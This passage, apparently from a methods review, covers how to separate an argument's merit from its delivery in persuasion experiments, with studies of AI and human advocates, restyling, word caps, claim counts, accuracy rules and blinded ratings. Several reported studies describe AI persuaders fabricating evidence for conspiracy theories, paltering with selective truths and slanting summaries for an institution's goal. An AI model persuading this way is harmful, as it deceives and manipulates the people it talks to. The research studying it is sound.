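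Röttger and colleagues then tested persuasion on 7,996 new readers. The AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones did. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed the impression a paragraph gave a lot, but there was no measurable advantage where it had changed the impression only slightly. Some of the persuasion may have come from added reasons or facts rather than from seeming confident and well educated, because the AI wrote every paragraph in this test from bullet points. The AI also generally changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the AI paragraphs with the largest changes were probably compared with worse writing. Repeating the test with rewrites of full paragraphs would give much better evidence about the effect of delivery.

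Instructing the AI to be faithful didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment with bullet points, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without such an instruction and 6.2 points more extreme when explicitly asked to preserve their position, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating ten versions and choosing the one that two trained models predicted would come closest to the writer's own position cut the figure to 3.4. This technique is useful for restyling, and safer than selecting rewrites because they change verdicts. But the chosen paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident than ordinary AI versions, because readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear. An experimenter who tries to vary only one of these impressions will usually change the others too.

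### Rewriting twice

Raters may confirm that a rewrite kept all the claims and still miss smaller changes, such as corrected spelling or smoother grammar. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a way to cancel these side effects. They have an AI model rewrite a text to add the style, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

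Here is how this would work for jargon, with invented figures for the share of judges each version convinces:

| Version | Text | Judges convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Original, plain | "The log shows the heater was of for two hours befor the fire, so it didnt start it." | 50% |
| First rewrite, with jargon | "Log data indicate a two-hour period of heater de-energisation prior to the fire, excluding it as the ignition source." | 61% |
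| Second rewrite, plain again | "The log shows the heater was off for two hours before the fire, so it didn't start it." | 57% |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original would credit jargon with 11 points. But the AI also corrected three typing errors, and the corrections are still there in the second rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites leaves 4 points for the jargon. In symbols, if the original convinces a share $b$, the style adds $s$ and the side effects add $e$, then

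$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{original} = (b + s + e) - b = s + e$$

$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{second rewrite} = (b + s + e) - (b + e) = s$$

The subtraction works only if the side effects are the same, on average, whether the AI adds the style or removes it, and if they simply add to the effect of the style. The second condition fails if typing errors make a formal argument look ridiculous but hardly matter in a chatty one. The method then measures the effect of jargon in clean text, which could differ from its effect in the original.

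Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where the true effect should be close to zero. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. A reward model, which is an AI model that scores text, rated the results. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite, because GPT-4o had also fixed the errors, and stayed at −5.6 after the second. With a single rewrite, starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score, and the apparent harm grew as the researchers added more errors. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed close to zero.

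These tests used AI scorers, but the procedure could also work with human judges if one group reads the first rewrite and another reads the second. Liu and colleagues' design has some of the same protection because an AI wrote both the plain and the altered speeches, so its general habits should appear in both.

The content check is still needed when an argument is rewritten twice. If the first rewrite drops the "two hours", the second will probably lack them too, so the comparison stays fair, although it now tests a less detailed argument. A claim that changes along with the style is a more serious problem. Suppose the jargon version says that the log "conclusively excludes" the heater, and the plain version goes back to saying that the heater "probably" didn't start the fire. Only the jargon version makes the stronger claim, so the claim's effect on judges is mistaken for an effect of the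 jargon. Raters should therefore compare the two rewrites with each other, because judges will see those texts.

### Adjusting for style without rewriting

Before AI models could rewrite arguments well, researchers had to separate style from content statistically, using arguments that people had already made. Wang and colleagues counted features such as pronouns, hedges, questions and emotional words in 118 public debates. A model that used only these features identified the winner in 66.1% of debates. When the model also inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side, it identified the winner in 73.7%, an increase of nine debates. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that content helps decide debates.

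Three people who didn't know the results gave some support to that reading. On average they judged 44.4% of topics strong for the winners and 30.1% strong for the losers, although they often disagreed with one another. The model's own measure of strength is harder to interpret because it comes partly from style. The model associated strong topics with the word "we" and with negative emotion, and weak ones with "you" and joyful words. Some of what it rated as strong content may therefore be effective style that the simpler model did not capture.

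Rankings of chatbots later used a more direct adjustment. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In 2024 the site introduced "style control", which adds differences in style to the usual formula for predicting votes:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{1-P(\text{A beats B})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma z$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $z$ is the difference between their answers in a feature such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward that feature. The ranking uses only the strengths. With several features, the formula has a term for each, with its own $z$ and $\gamma$.

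This is easy to do, even with a very large number of votes, but it can adjust only for features that somebody has counted. A count of headings doesn't capture a condescending tone or a well-timed concession. Style also tends to go along with content. Longer answers often contain more claims, and an advocate who has the power log will use more numbers and concrete words than one who has no evidence. Adjusting for concrete words therefore removes some of the credit that belongs to the log, while not adjusting leaves in whatever effect the words have by themselves. More data won't fix this, because the advocates chose their style to suit what they had to say.

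Restyling breaks that connection by letting the experimenter decide which arguments get which style. For example, when Reber and colleagues compared existing texts without adjustment, length appeared to affect several reward models' scores much more than it did when they used two rewrites. Statistical adjustment might have reduced that difference, but only by accounting for the confounding features someone had thought to measure. Adjustment is still useful for studying how a past debate's original audience made up its mind, since nobody can show that audience a different version.

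## Number, accuracy and choice of claims: when content persuades without being sound

If an experimenter rewrites both sides' speeches in the same plain style and the stronger advocate keeps nearly all of the lead, then the lead comes mostly from content. That content may still be unsound. In the warehouse case, an advocate who blames the heater could win without a sound argument in at least three ways, and there is a different test for each.

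| What wins | What the advocate does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Makes forty small points about the heater, more than the judge can check | Cap the advocate's words and speed |
| Falsehood | Invents an inspection report that condemns the heater | Require accurate claims |
| Selective truth | Lists three real complaints and leaves out the power log | Compare the speech with all the evidence the advocate had |

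### Capping words and speed

The best evidence on the number of claims comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Kobi Hackenburg and others published in June 2026 and revised in November. It covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI advocate, and rated it again. The experimenters measured how much further opinions moved than after a non-political chat.

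The proposals had no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether anyone moved toward the truth. The participants didn't give verdicts either, but the share of initial opponents who ended up supporting the advocate's position is close to a win rate. That share was 48% after talking to an AI and 24% to 34% after talking to human advocates, depending on the group.

The strongest of those groups was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI models outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and ordinary people by 8.2.

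The experimenters then tried to close the gap by working on both sides, starting with the debaters. They coached 43 of them over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

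The experimenters also made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

| Advocate | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the uncapped AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| Capped AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Uncapped AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

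(The debaters' claim counts follow from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. The gap of 6.0 points is larger than the 4.6 above because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment.)

The cap reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The capped AI's conversations had about as many turns as the uncapped AI's, so the uncapped AI hadn't won by keeping people talking.

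AI models follow word limits only loosely, so the experimenters reset the limit every day. If $E$ is the average length they want, $M$ is the average so far and $p$ is the share of the data already collected, the next limit is

$$L = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

Suppose the target is 51 words, and the first 40% of the data averages 60. The limit for the rest is then $(51 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 45$ words. This method matches the overall average to the target, but individual messages can still be much longer or shorter.

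#### What a cap can and cannot show

The result shows that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write and how fast, but not that the extra material was unsound, because an advocate with thirty good reasons would also suffer from having room for only ten. Testing for soundness would require cases where the correct answer is known. If lifting the cap raises the win rate by 10 points whether the advocate is right or wrong, the extra volume is rhetorical. If it raises the win rate from 70% to 85% when the advocate is right, but only from 40% to 45% when the advocate is wrong, most of the extra volume is useful.

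The cap also changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once. A wait of a minute and a half gives people time to think of objections, whatever the message contains. Further conditions could separate these effects:

- long messages that arrive slowly;
- short messages that arrive at once;
- long messages that contain few claims.

Length alone can sway AI judges a great deal. Zhao and colleagues found that blank filler persuaded them almost as well as real reasoning. In another of their tests, raising the limit on an AI persuader's message length usually made it more persuasive, though the increase was not steady.

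There is some evidence that information mattered more than length or speed in the conversations with people. When the experimenters capped the AI, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human advocates' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share. If its fast, long messages had merely overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. But so little was left of either effect that the comparison is weak evidence.

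### Counting claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes much of the AI's advantage to its higher claim density. Across 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with the capped AI, a linear fit on the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was weaker when only accurate claims were counted (R² = 0.75). If people had been responding to sound evidence, accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

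Participants also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of an advocate's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the advocate had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The two R² figures are imprecise because they rest on only 13 averages. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.67 to 0.97 for the first and 0.36 to 0.92 for the second. Errors in fact-checking could also make accurate claims look like a worse predictor than they are. Averaging removes the differences between individuals, so the R² of 0.89 doesn't measure how well claim counts explain why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

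The table of advocates also suggests that claim density doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The capped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or had some other skill that made up for the difference. Words of conviction such as "completely" may have helped Claude in the quiz run by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, but they don't explain the AI's lead here, since it used fewer of them than the humans did.

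#### Three explanations for the effect of numbers

Hackenburg and his co-authors offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

1. Each claim adds a little to the case.
2. A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
3. People take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

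These explanations differ in how far they imply that persuasion reflects merit. If each claim adds a little and the claims are sound, people are responding much as they should. If people just need to hear the one argument that suits them, an advocate can succeed by trying many arguments, good or bad. If people respond only to the number of claims, adding more is purely a rhetorical tactic, even though each claim is part of the content.

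An experiment could help tell the two explanations apart by adding true but irrelevant claims to a speech. Ten remarks about the heater's colour and date of manufacture have no bearing on the fire, so they should make the speech more persuasive only if people are going by the number of claims. To test the second explanation, an experimenter could ask each person which argument they find most convincing, then present it alone. If it persuades nearly as well as the full list, the other claims mattered little.

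#### Randomised instructions

Nobody randomised the number of claims in these conversations, so its link with persuasion may not be causal. A curious participant might ask for more evidence and also be more willing to change their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author, comes closer to a causal test. It had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and gave the models one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or providing facts and evidence.

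Telling the AI to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, which also included different models and training methods. However, the instruction to provide facts may have changed more than the number of claims. Scientific American similarly reported that chatbots arguing about elections were less persuasive when they didn't back up their arguments with evidence.

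A figure such as 0.30 points per claim shouldn't be applied to other studies. The uncapped AI in the 2026 experiments made about 25 more claims than the capped one. At that rate the difference would be 7.5 points, but it was 4.2, probably because each additional claim adds less than the one before.

The number of claims also depends on the model and on how a claim is defined. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study, which used the same persuasion instructions. A newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison wasn't controlled. An experimenter should therefore count every advocate's claims with the same procedure and have people check a sample.

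### Requiring accuracy

AI advocates often become less accurate as they become more persuasive, but this doesn't show that inaccurate claims make them more persuasive. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 4.7 and 0.9 across all conditions. Since both kinds increased, either could explain the greater persuasiveness.

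In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether adding falsehoods makes a model more persuasive by telling one to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

The other way is to remove falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the first two experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. In the third, it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

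| AI advocate | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy rule, the AI could raise belief about as well as it could lower it. The rule cut the increase to 4.6 points but barely changed the decrease.

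This is a direct test of how much persuasion depends on falsehood, because the advocate and the assigned position stay the same while the permission to make things up disappears. The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same model. A simple measure is the share of the effect that the rule removes:

$$\text{dependence on falsehood} = 1 - \frac{\text{effect with the accuracy rule}}{\text{effect without it}}$$

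This gives $1 - 4.6/11.9 = 61\%$ when the AI argued for a theory and $1 - 11.0/12.9 = 15\%$ when it argued against one, though the 15% could be due to chance. The number of claims can't explain much of the difference, since conversations averaged 12.6 substantive, checkable claims without the rule and 12.0 with it.

A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI arguing against a theory was nearly always on the right side. The right side had an advantage of 1.0 point without the accuracy rule and 6.4 points with it.

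#### When the advocate gives up

The 61% overstates how much a determined advocate would lose. Under the accuracy rule, the AI failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. If $x$ is the average change in the other conversations, then

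$$0.852x + 0.148 \times (-14.4) = 4.6$$

so $x$ is about 7.9. Costello and colleagues likewise report that the AI kept 64% of its usual effect when it did argue for the theory. By that measure, dependence on falsehood is only 36%.

It seems best to report both figures, as with the single advocates who conceded. When an advocate runs out of honest things to say, we learn something about the merits of the case, but the AI may also have given up because of how its developers trained it.

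Participants in the third experiment were also recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Age didn't reliably predict how far people's views moved, so this probably matters little, but it would be better to randomly assign participants from a single pool to advocates with and without the rule.

#### Why accuracy matters if nobody notices it

These results seem to conflict with the finding that accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally well. A likely explanation is that people can't tell the two apart during a conversation, but fewer convincing true claims support false conclusions. On a political proposal, both sides can usually find plenty of true claims. An advocate for a false conspiracy theory may have to invent the most persuasive evidence, and a rule requiring accuracy prevents the advocate from using it, even though the audience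 would not have noticed it was false.

In the first conspiracy experiment, people even rated the AI's arguments slightly stronger when it argued for a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against one (3.84). But the true side produced large shifts more often, which the averages don't show. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far.

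Advocates that make more false claims aren't necessarily more persuasive, either. In a fourth experiment, which also allowed invention, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But Claude raised belief in the theories the most, by 23 points, compared with 21 for Grok and 16 for Gemini. The comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't show that falsehoods make an advocate less persuasive. It is still a good reason not to use an advocate's error rate to measure how much it relies on errors to persuade.

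An accuracy rule should also apply to advocates arguing for the correct answer. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advocates made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. One person defended a correct answer by saying that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". An advocate who can win a true case only by inventing reasons isn't good at finding the case's merits, even though the judge reaches the right answer.

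### Measuring what was left out

Most of the 4.6 points that remained under the accuracy rule probably came from true claims that gave a misleading picture, which psychologists call paltering. This tactic also seems to have worked when the AI was free to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

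But the 4.6 points aren't a clean measure of selective truth, because about 6% of the claims were still false. Some true facts are also evidence for a false theory, and a reasonable person who hears one for the first time should believe the theory a little more. If the heater really had drawn three complaints, someone who knew nothing else about the fire would be right to suspect it more. An experimenter has to know what else the advocate could have told that person before calling the speech misleading.

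*RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the relevant evidence and context warrant, so a message can mislead even if every statement in it is true. People find this hard to judge from a transcript alone. When two researchers from Jones and colleagues' team labelled the same conversations, they agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

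Selective truth is also hard to study by itself in their conversations, because advocates used misleading statements without false ones in only 51 of 3,563. AI advocates who made misleading statements succeeded more often, with about 1.5 times the odds after adjustment for which side was right and how confident the judge had been, but that doesn't show that the statements caused the success.

#### A fixed set of facts

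The comparison becomes much easier if the experimenter supplies all the evidence. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a health insurance plan. Each scenario includes three facts in favour and three against. An AI model summarised the facts twice, first as a neutral helper and then on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular decision, such as an insurer seeking more customers. The difference between the two summaries shows what the goal changed.

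Two of their measures are easy to apply to an advocate's speech:

$$\text{selection} = \frac{\text{favourable facts included}}{\text{favourable facts available}} - \frac{\text{unfavourable facts included}}{\text{unfavourable facts available}}$$

$$\text{emphasis} = \frac{\text{words on favourable facts} - \text{words on unfavourable facts}}{\text{words on both}}$$

Suppose the warehouse file has three facts that point to the heater, all of them complaints, and three that point to the wiring. A neutral summary that includes all six and gives each side 60 words scores zero on both selection and emphasis. An advocate against the heater includes all three complaints and one wiring fact, with 90 words on the complaints and 10 on the wiring. That summary scores $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$ on selection and $(90 - 10)/100 = 0.80$ on emphasis.

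The 12 AI models and settings that Giannouris and colleagues tested included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts when neutral and 98.5% when they had a goal. But with a goal, they more often put favourable facts first and described the facts in more favourable terms, as when an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs became "just $8,900". In the terms used here, these are mostly changes in delivery, so a check that looked only for missing facts would have found almost nothing.

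Advocates may still leave things out often. These models had only six facts and were asked for a summary, so an omission would have been easy to notice. An advocate in a debate may have hundreds of facts, little space and no duty to help the other side.

The researchers also checked whether their scores matched people's impressions. Two readers saw all six facts and both summaries, without knowing which was neutral. The researchers asked them which summary would make someone more likely to take the institution's preferred action, and which gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. For the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores, the readers chose the goal-driven summary as more persuasive in 80% of judgements and as more misleading in 56%. For the 25 with the lowest scores, the figures were 50% and 14%. Asking both questions is useful because a summary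 can persuade people without misleading them.

#### Putting the missing facts back

The selection score weights all facts equally, so leaving out the power log counts the same as leaving out a minor detail. A better way to measure an omission's effect is to restore the missing facts and see whether judges change their minds. In an invented example, 60% of judges side with the advocate who lists the complaints about the heater. A second group reads the same speech followed by a neutral note of what it left out, including the log, and only 35% side with the advocate. A third group reads the speech followed by an equally long note of irrelevant facts, and 58% side with the advocate. The difference between the two groups that read a note shows that 23 percentage points of the advocate's support depended on the omission.

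This measures selective truth only if the advocate had the whole file. An advocate who never found the log would give the same speech as one who hid it, and would lose just as many points when the facts were restored. If advocates do their own research, the experimenter should therefore record what each of them found, to avoid mistaking a failure to find relevant facts for a deliberate choice to mislead.

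## Blinded expert ratings of argument quality

In many disputes, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, nobody can look up the right answer, so an experimenter can't calculate discrimination or the judge's accuracy. The same is true of most questions of policy and ethics. Forecasts can eventually be checked, but perhaps only years after the debate. In such cases the experimenter can ask experts to rate each advocate's reasons without telling them who argued or who won. If the advocates who win more often also give better reasons, they are probably winning at least partly on merit.

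### What to hide from the raters

- Who the advocate was, since a champion's name can make ordinary arguments look clever.
- Whether the advocate was a human or an AI.
- Who won, because a rater who knows the verdict may look for reasons to justify it. People who gave the verdicts shouldn't rate the arguments either.
- The correct answer, where there is one.
- The original wording, where possible. Raters can work from a plain list of claims, or from versions of both speeches rewritten in the same style.

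The AI label has a surprisingly large effect on how people judge arguments. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that people rated identical texts far more highly when a label said a human had written them. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) played recordings of debates involving AI to 15 listeners, using similar voices for both sides. The five who didn't know an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the ten who did. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few listeners, but it is large enough to obscure most differences between advocates.

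AI graders also need to be blinded to authorship. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer gave research papers significantly lower ratings when a statement named an AI as the author. Statements that the author had used AI for help with writing or code made no significant difference.

Removing the label may not be enough to blind raters, because many people can recognise an AI's style. The evaluators in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compared pairs of debates with the sources hidden and the order randomised, and were instructed not to guess whether a human or an AI had written the text. But people can't always help guessing, so it is worth asking raters afterwards who they think wrote each argument. Guesses that beat chance would show that the blinding partly failed.

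### What to ask

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) defines 15 dimensions of argument quality, drawing on theories of argument going back to Aristotle. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall into three groups.

| Main dimension | What it measures | Its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Whether the premises justify the conclusion | Acceptable premises, relevance, sufficiency |
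| Effectiveness | Whether the case persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Whether the case helps to resolve the issue | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to a resolution, answers to foreseeable objections |

An argument's merit depends mostly on how cogent it is and how well it answers objections. Suppose an advocate supports the driving charge because traffic fell by a fifth in another city that introduced one. The rater should ask whether traffic there really fell, whether that city is similar enough for the comparison to be relevant, and whether one city is sufficient evidence. The rater should also check whether the advocate has answered the objection that the charge would burden poorer drivers most. The rater should score the speech's persuasiveness separately.

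"Acceptable" here means that a premise is rationally worth believing, not that it is true, so a plausible statistic that the advocate made up could pass. Someone should therefore check the facts first and give the raters the results.

Raters find it hard to separate merit from persuasiveness. Three of the researchers who devised the dimensions scored 304 short online arguments, and their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Good reasons may be persuasive, but a rater's general impression may also affect both scores. Cogency correlated less with clarity (0.41) and emotional appeal (0.27), so narrower questions about delivery seem to help. Experimenters can also have different people score merit and persuasiveness, so that no one person's impression affects both.

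Scores for persuasiveness and logic can produce very different rankings. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 22 human and AI debaters after 192 debates. In 9,702 comparisons by crowd workers, the nine AI debaters took the top nine places for persuasiveness. An automated assessment of the debaters' logic produced a substantially different order, in which the humans were much more competitive. The weight this second ranking deserves depends on how accurately the automated grader assesses logic.

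#### Combining the scores

Adding up scores for different qualities is a mistake if the aim is to isolate merit. As a quality check on their detective debates, Liu and colleagues had an AI model give each side up to five points for each of six qualities: clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. A side needed 27 points out of 30 to pass, so a debater with full marks for everything else could pass with only two points for evidence. That may be tolerable in a check for badly written debates, but the total would be useless as a measure of merit.

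Averaging scores can mislead even when every question is about merit. If the claim about the other city's traffic is false, the argument fails, however relevant the claim would have been. Yet scores of 1 for truth, 5 for relevance and 5 for sufficiency still average 3.7. Taking the lowest score is closer to the definition of cogency, which requires all three qualities. The experimenter should choose the scoring rule before looking at who won.

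### How many raters

Experts often disagree about which argument is more persuasive. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 agreements would be expected by chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed at about the same rate, 56% of the time.

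Those raters were judging persuasiveness, but merit is also hard to rate consistently. Before Wachsmuth and colleagues refined their instructions, seven of them rated 20 comments on the quality dimensions. Their agreement was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect. In the main study, agreement between the two raters who agreed most ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the dimension.

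Raters sometimes disagree because they read the text differently. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an online post that defends censorship after explaining that the writer's government allows no free speech, "so I have to argue for this side." The post is probably ironic. Three trained linguists rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. Their colleagues had also struggled to tell the 15 dimensions apart, so the study kept only the three main ones and overall quality.

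Using more raters reduces the noise. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the arguments, as opposed to the quirks of whoever happened to rate them. If one rater has reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, five raters give

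$$r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.3}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} = \frac{1.5}{2.2} \approx 0.68$$

Ten such raters would reach a reliability of about 0.81. The two law graduates' agreement implies a reliability of only about 0.1 per rater, and it would take 36 raters like them to reach 0.8. Improving the instructions and narrowing the questions would then probably be a better use of money than adding raters.

The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If all five overrate confident prose, averaging their scores preserves the mistake, and their agreement makes the ratings look more reliable.

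### Does the stronger advocate's lead shrink?

The experimenter can then use the ratings to test how much of the stronger advocate's lead they account for. The usual method is a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the advocate's identity and the raters' scores for the argument's merit. If the stronger advocate still wins far more often than a weaker one with equally rated arguments, something other than rated merit explains the rest of the lead.

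Noisy ratings make merit look less important to winning than it is. Some arguments get high scores only because they drew generous raters, and these win no more often than other arguments of equal merit. In a simple model where each point of merit adds the same amount to the win rate, the estimated effect of merit equals its true effect multiplied by the ratings' reliability.

Suppose a stronger advocate leads by 20 percentage points, of which 15 come from merit. With raters whose individual reliability is 0.3, the analysis would give these results:

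| Number of raters | Reliability | Lead that rated merit accounts for | Lead left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 4.5 points | 15.5 points |
| 5 | 0.68 | 10.2 points | 9.8 points |
| 10 | 0.81 | 12.2 points | 7.8 points |
| Perfect ratings | 1.00 | 15.0 points | 5.0 points |

With one rater, an experimenter would conclude that merit explains less than a quarter of the lead, when it really explains three quarters. Dividing by the reliability corrects for this, since 10.2 divided by 0.68 is 15. But the reliability has to come from comparing arguments by the same advocate, because raters may easily see that one advocate is better than another and still be poor at ranking either one's arguments.

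A shared taste for polish has the opposite effect. If raters give well-delivered arguments extra marks for merit, holding their ratings constant also removes some of the effect of delivery. In the example, this could eliminate the remaining 5 points, so merit would seem to explain everything. Noise and shared taste may partly cancel out, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

With blinded ratings, someone who finds good reasons may also be good at timing them, and the model can adjust only for what the raters noticed. If the stronger advocate's lead doesn't shrink after this adjustment, they may be winning through rhetoric, or the raters may have missed what was good about the arguments. An argument swap gives stronger evidence because it separates content from delivery by design.

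### Blind ratings of AI and human debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written-up debates. Five raters read each anonymised debate, picked a winner, and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. The AI won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most dimensions of substance, such as evidence and originality.

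If the AI's substance was equal and its presentation better, it would be expected to win clearly more than half the time, which it did not. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI held its own through presentation. Presentation may have counted for little, or the AI may have been weaker in some way that the dimensions missed. The win rate is also imprecise. With 100 debates and five verdicts on each, the margin of error is between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on how often the five raters agreed.

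The raters' scores shouldn't count as expert opinion, because the "human experts" in the study's title are the debaters, and Belluzzo and colleagues describe the raters only as "independent". The raters also chose the winner, and their own views tended to shift toward the side they had picked. Someone who has just decided that a debater won may well give that debater's evidence a higher score. Belluzzo and colleagues also counted "convincingness" as a dimension of substance, although an unsound argument can be convincing.

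In De Wynter and Yuan's study, five professional annotators scored 51 debates without knowing that some of the debaters were AI models. For each argument, they recorded whether it gave reasons, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. They also scored how convincing the argument was and whether it dealt with counterarguments, and gave it a total between −2 and 2. After scoring the arguments, they named a winner. Their agreement averaged 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on who had won.

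Agreement of 0.86 is unusually high for this kind of work. The researchers probably raised it by revising the instructions after a practice round and by using three-point scales for most of the questions. The debates also included light topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, so experts rating arguments about a technical policy might agree much less.

Excluding draws, the annotators' chosen winner did not have the higher argument total in 27% of cases. Rhetoric could explain this, but so could a single decisive argument. In the warehouse dispute, the power log might earn two points while three complaints about the heater earn one each, and a sensible judge would still find the log more convincing. Raters should therefore also rate how much the whole case should sway a reasonable person who has heard both sides.

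### Who notices factual errors

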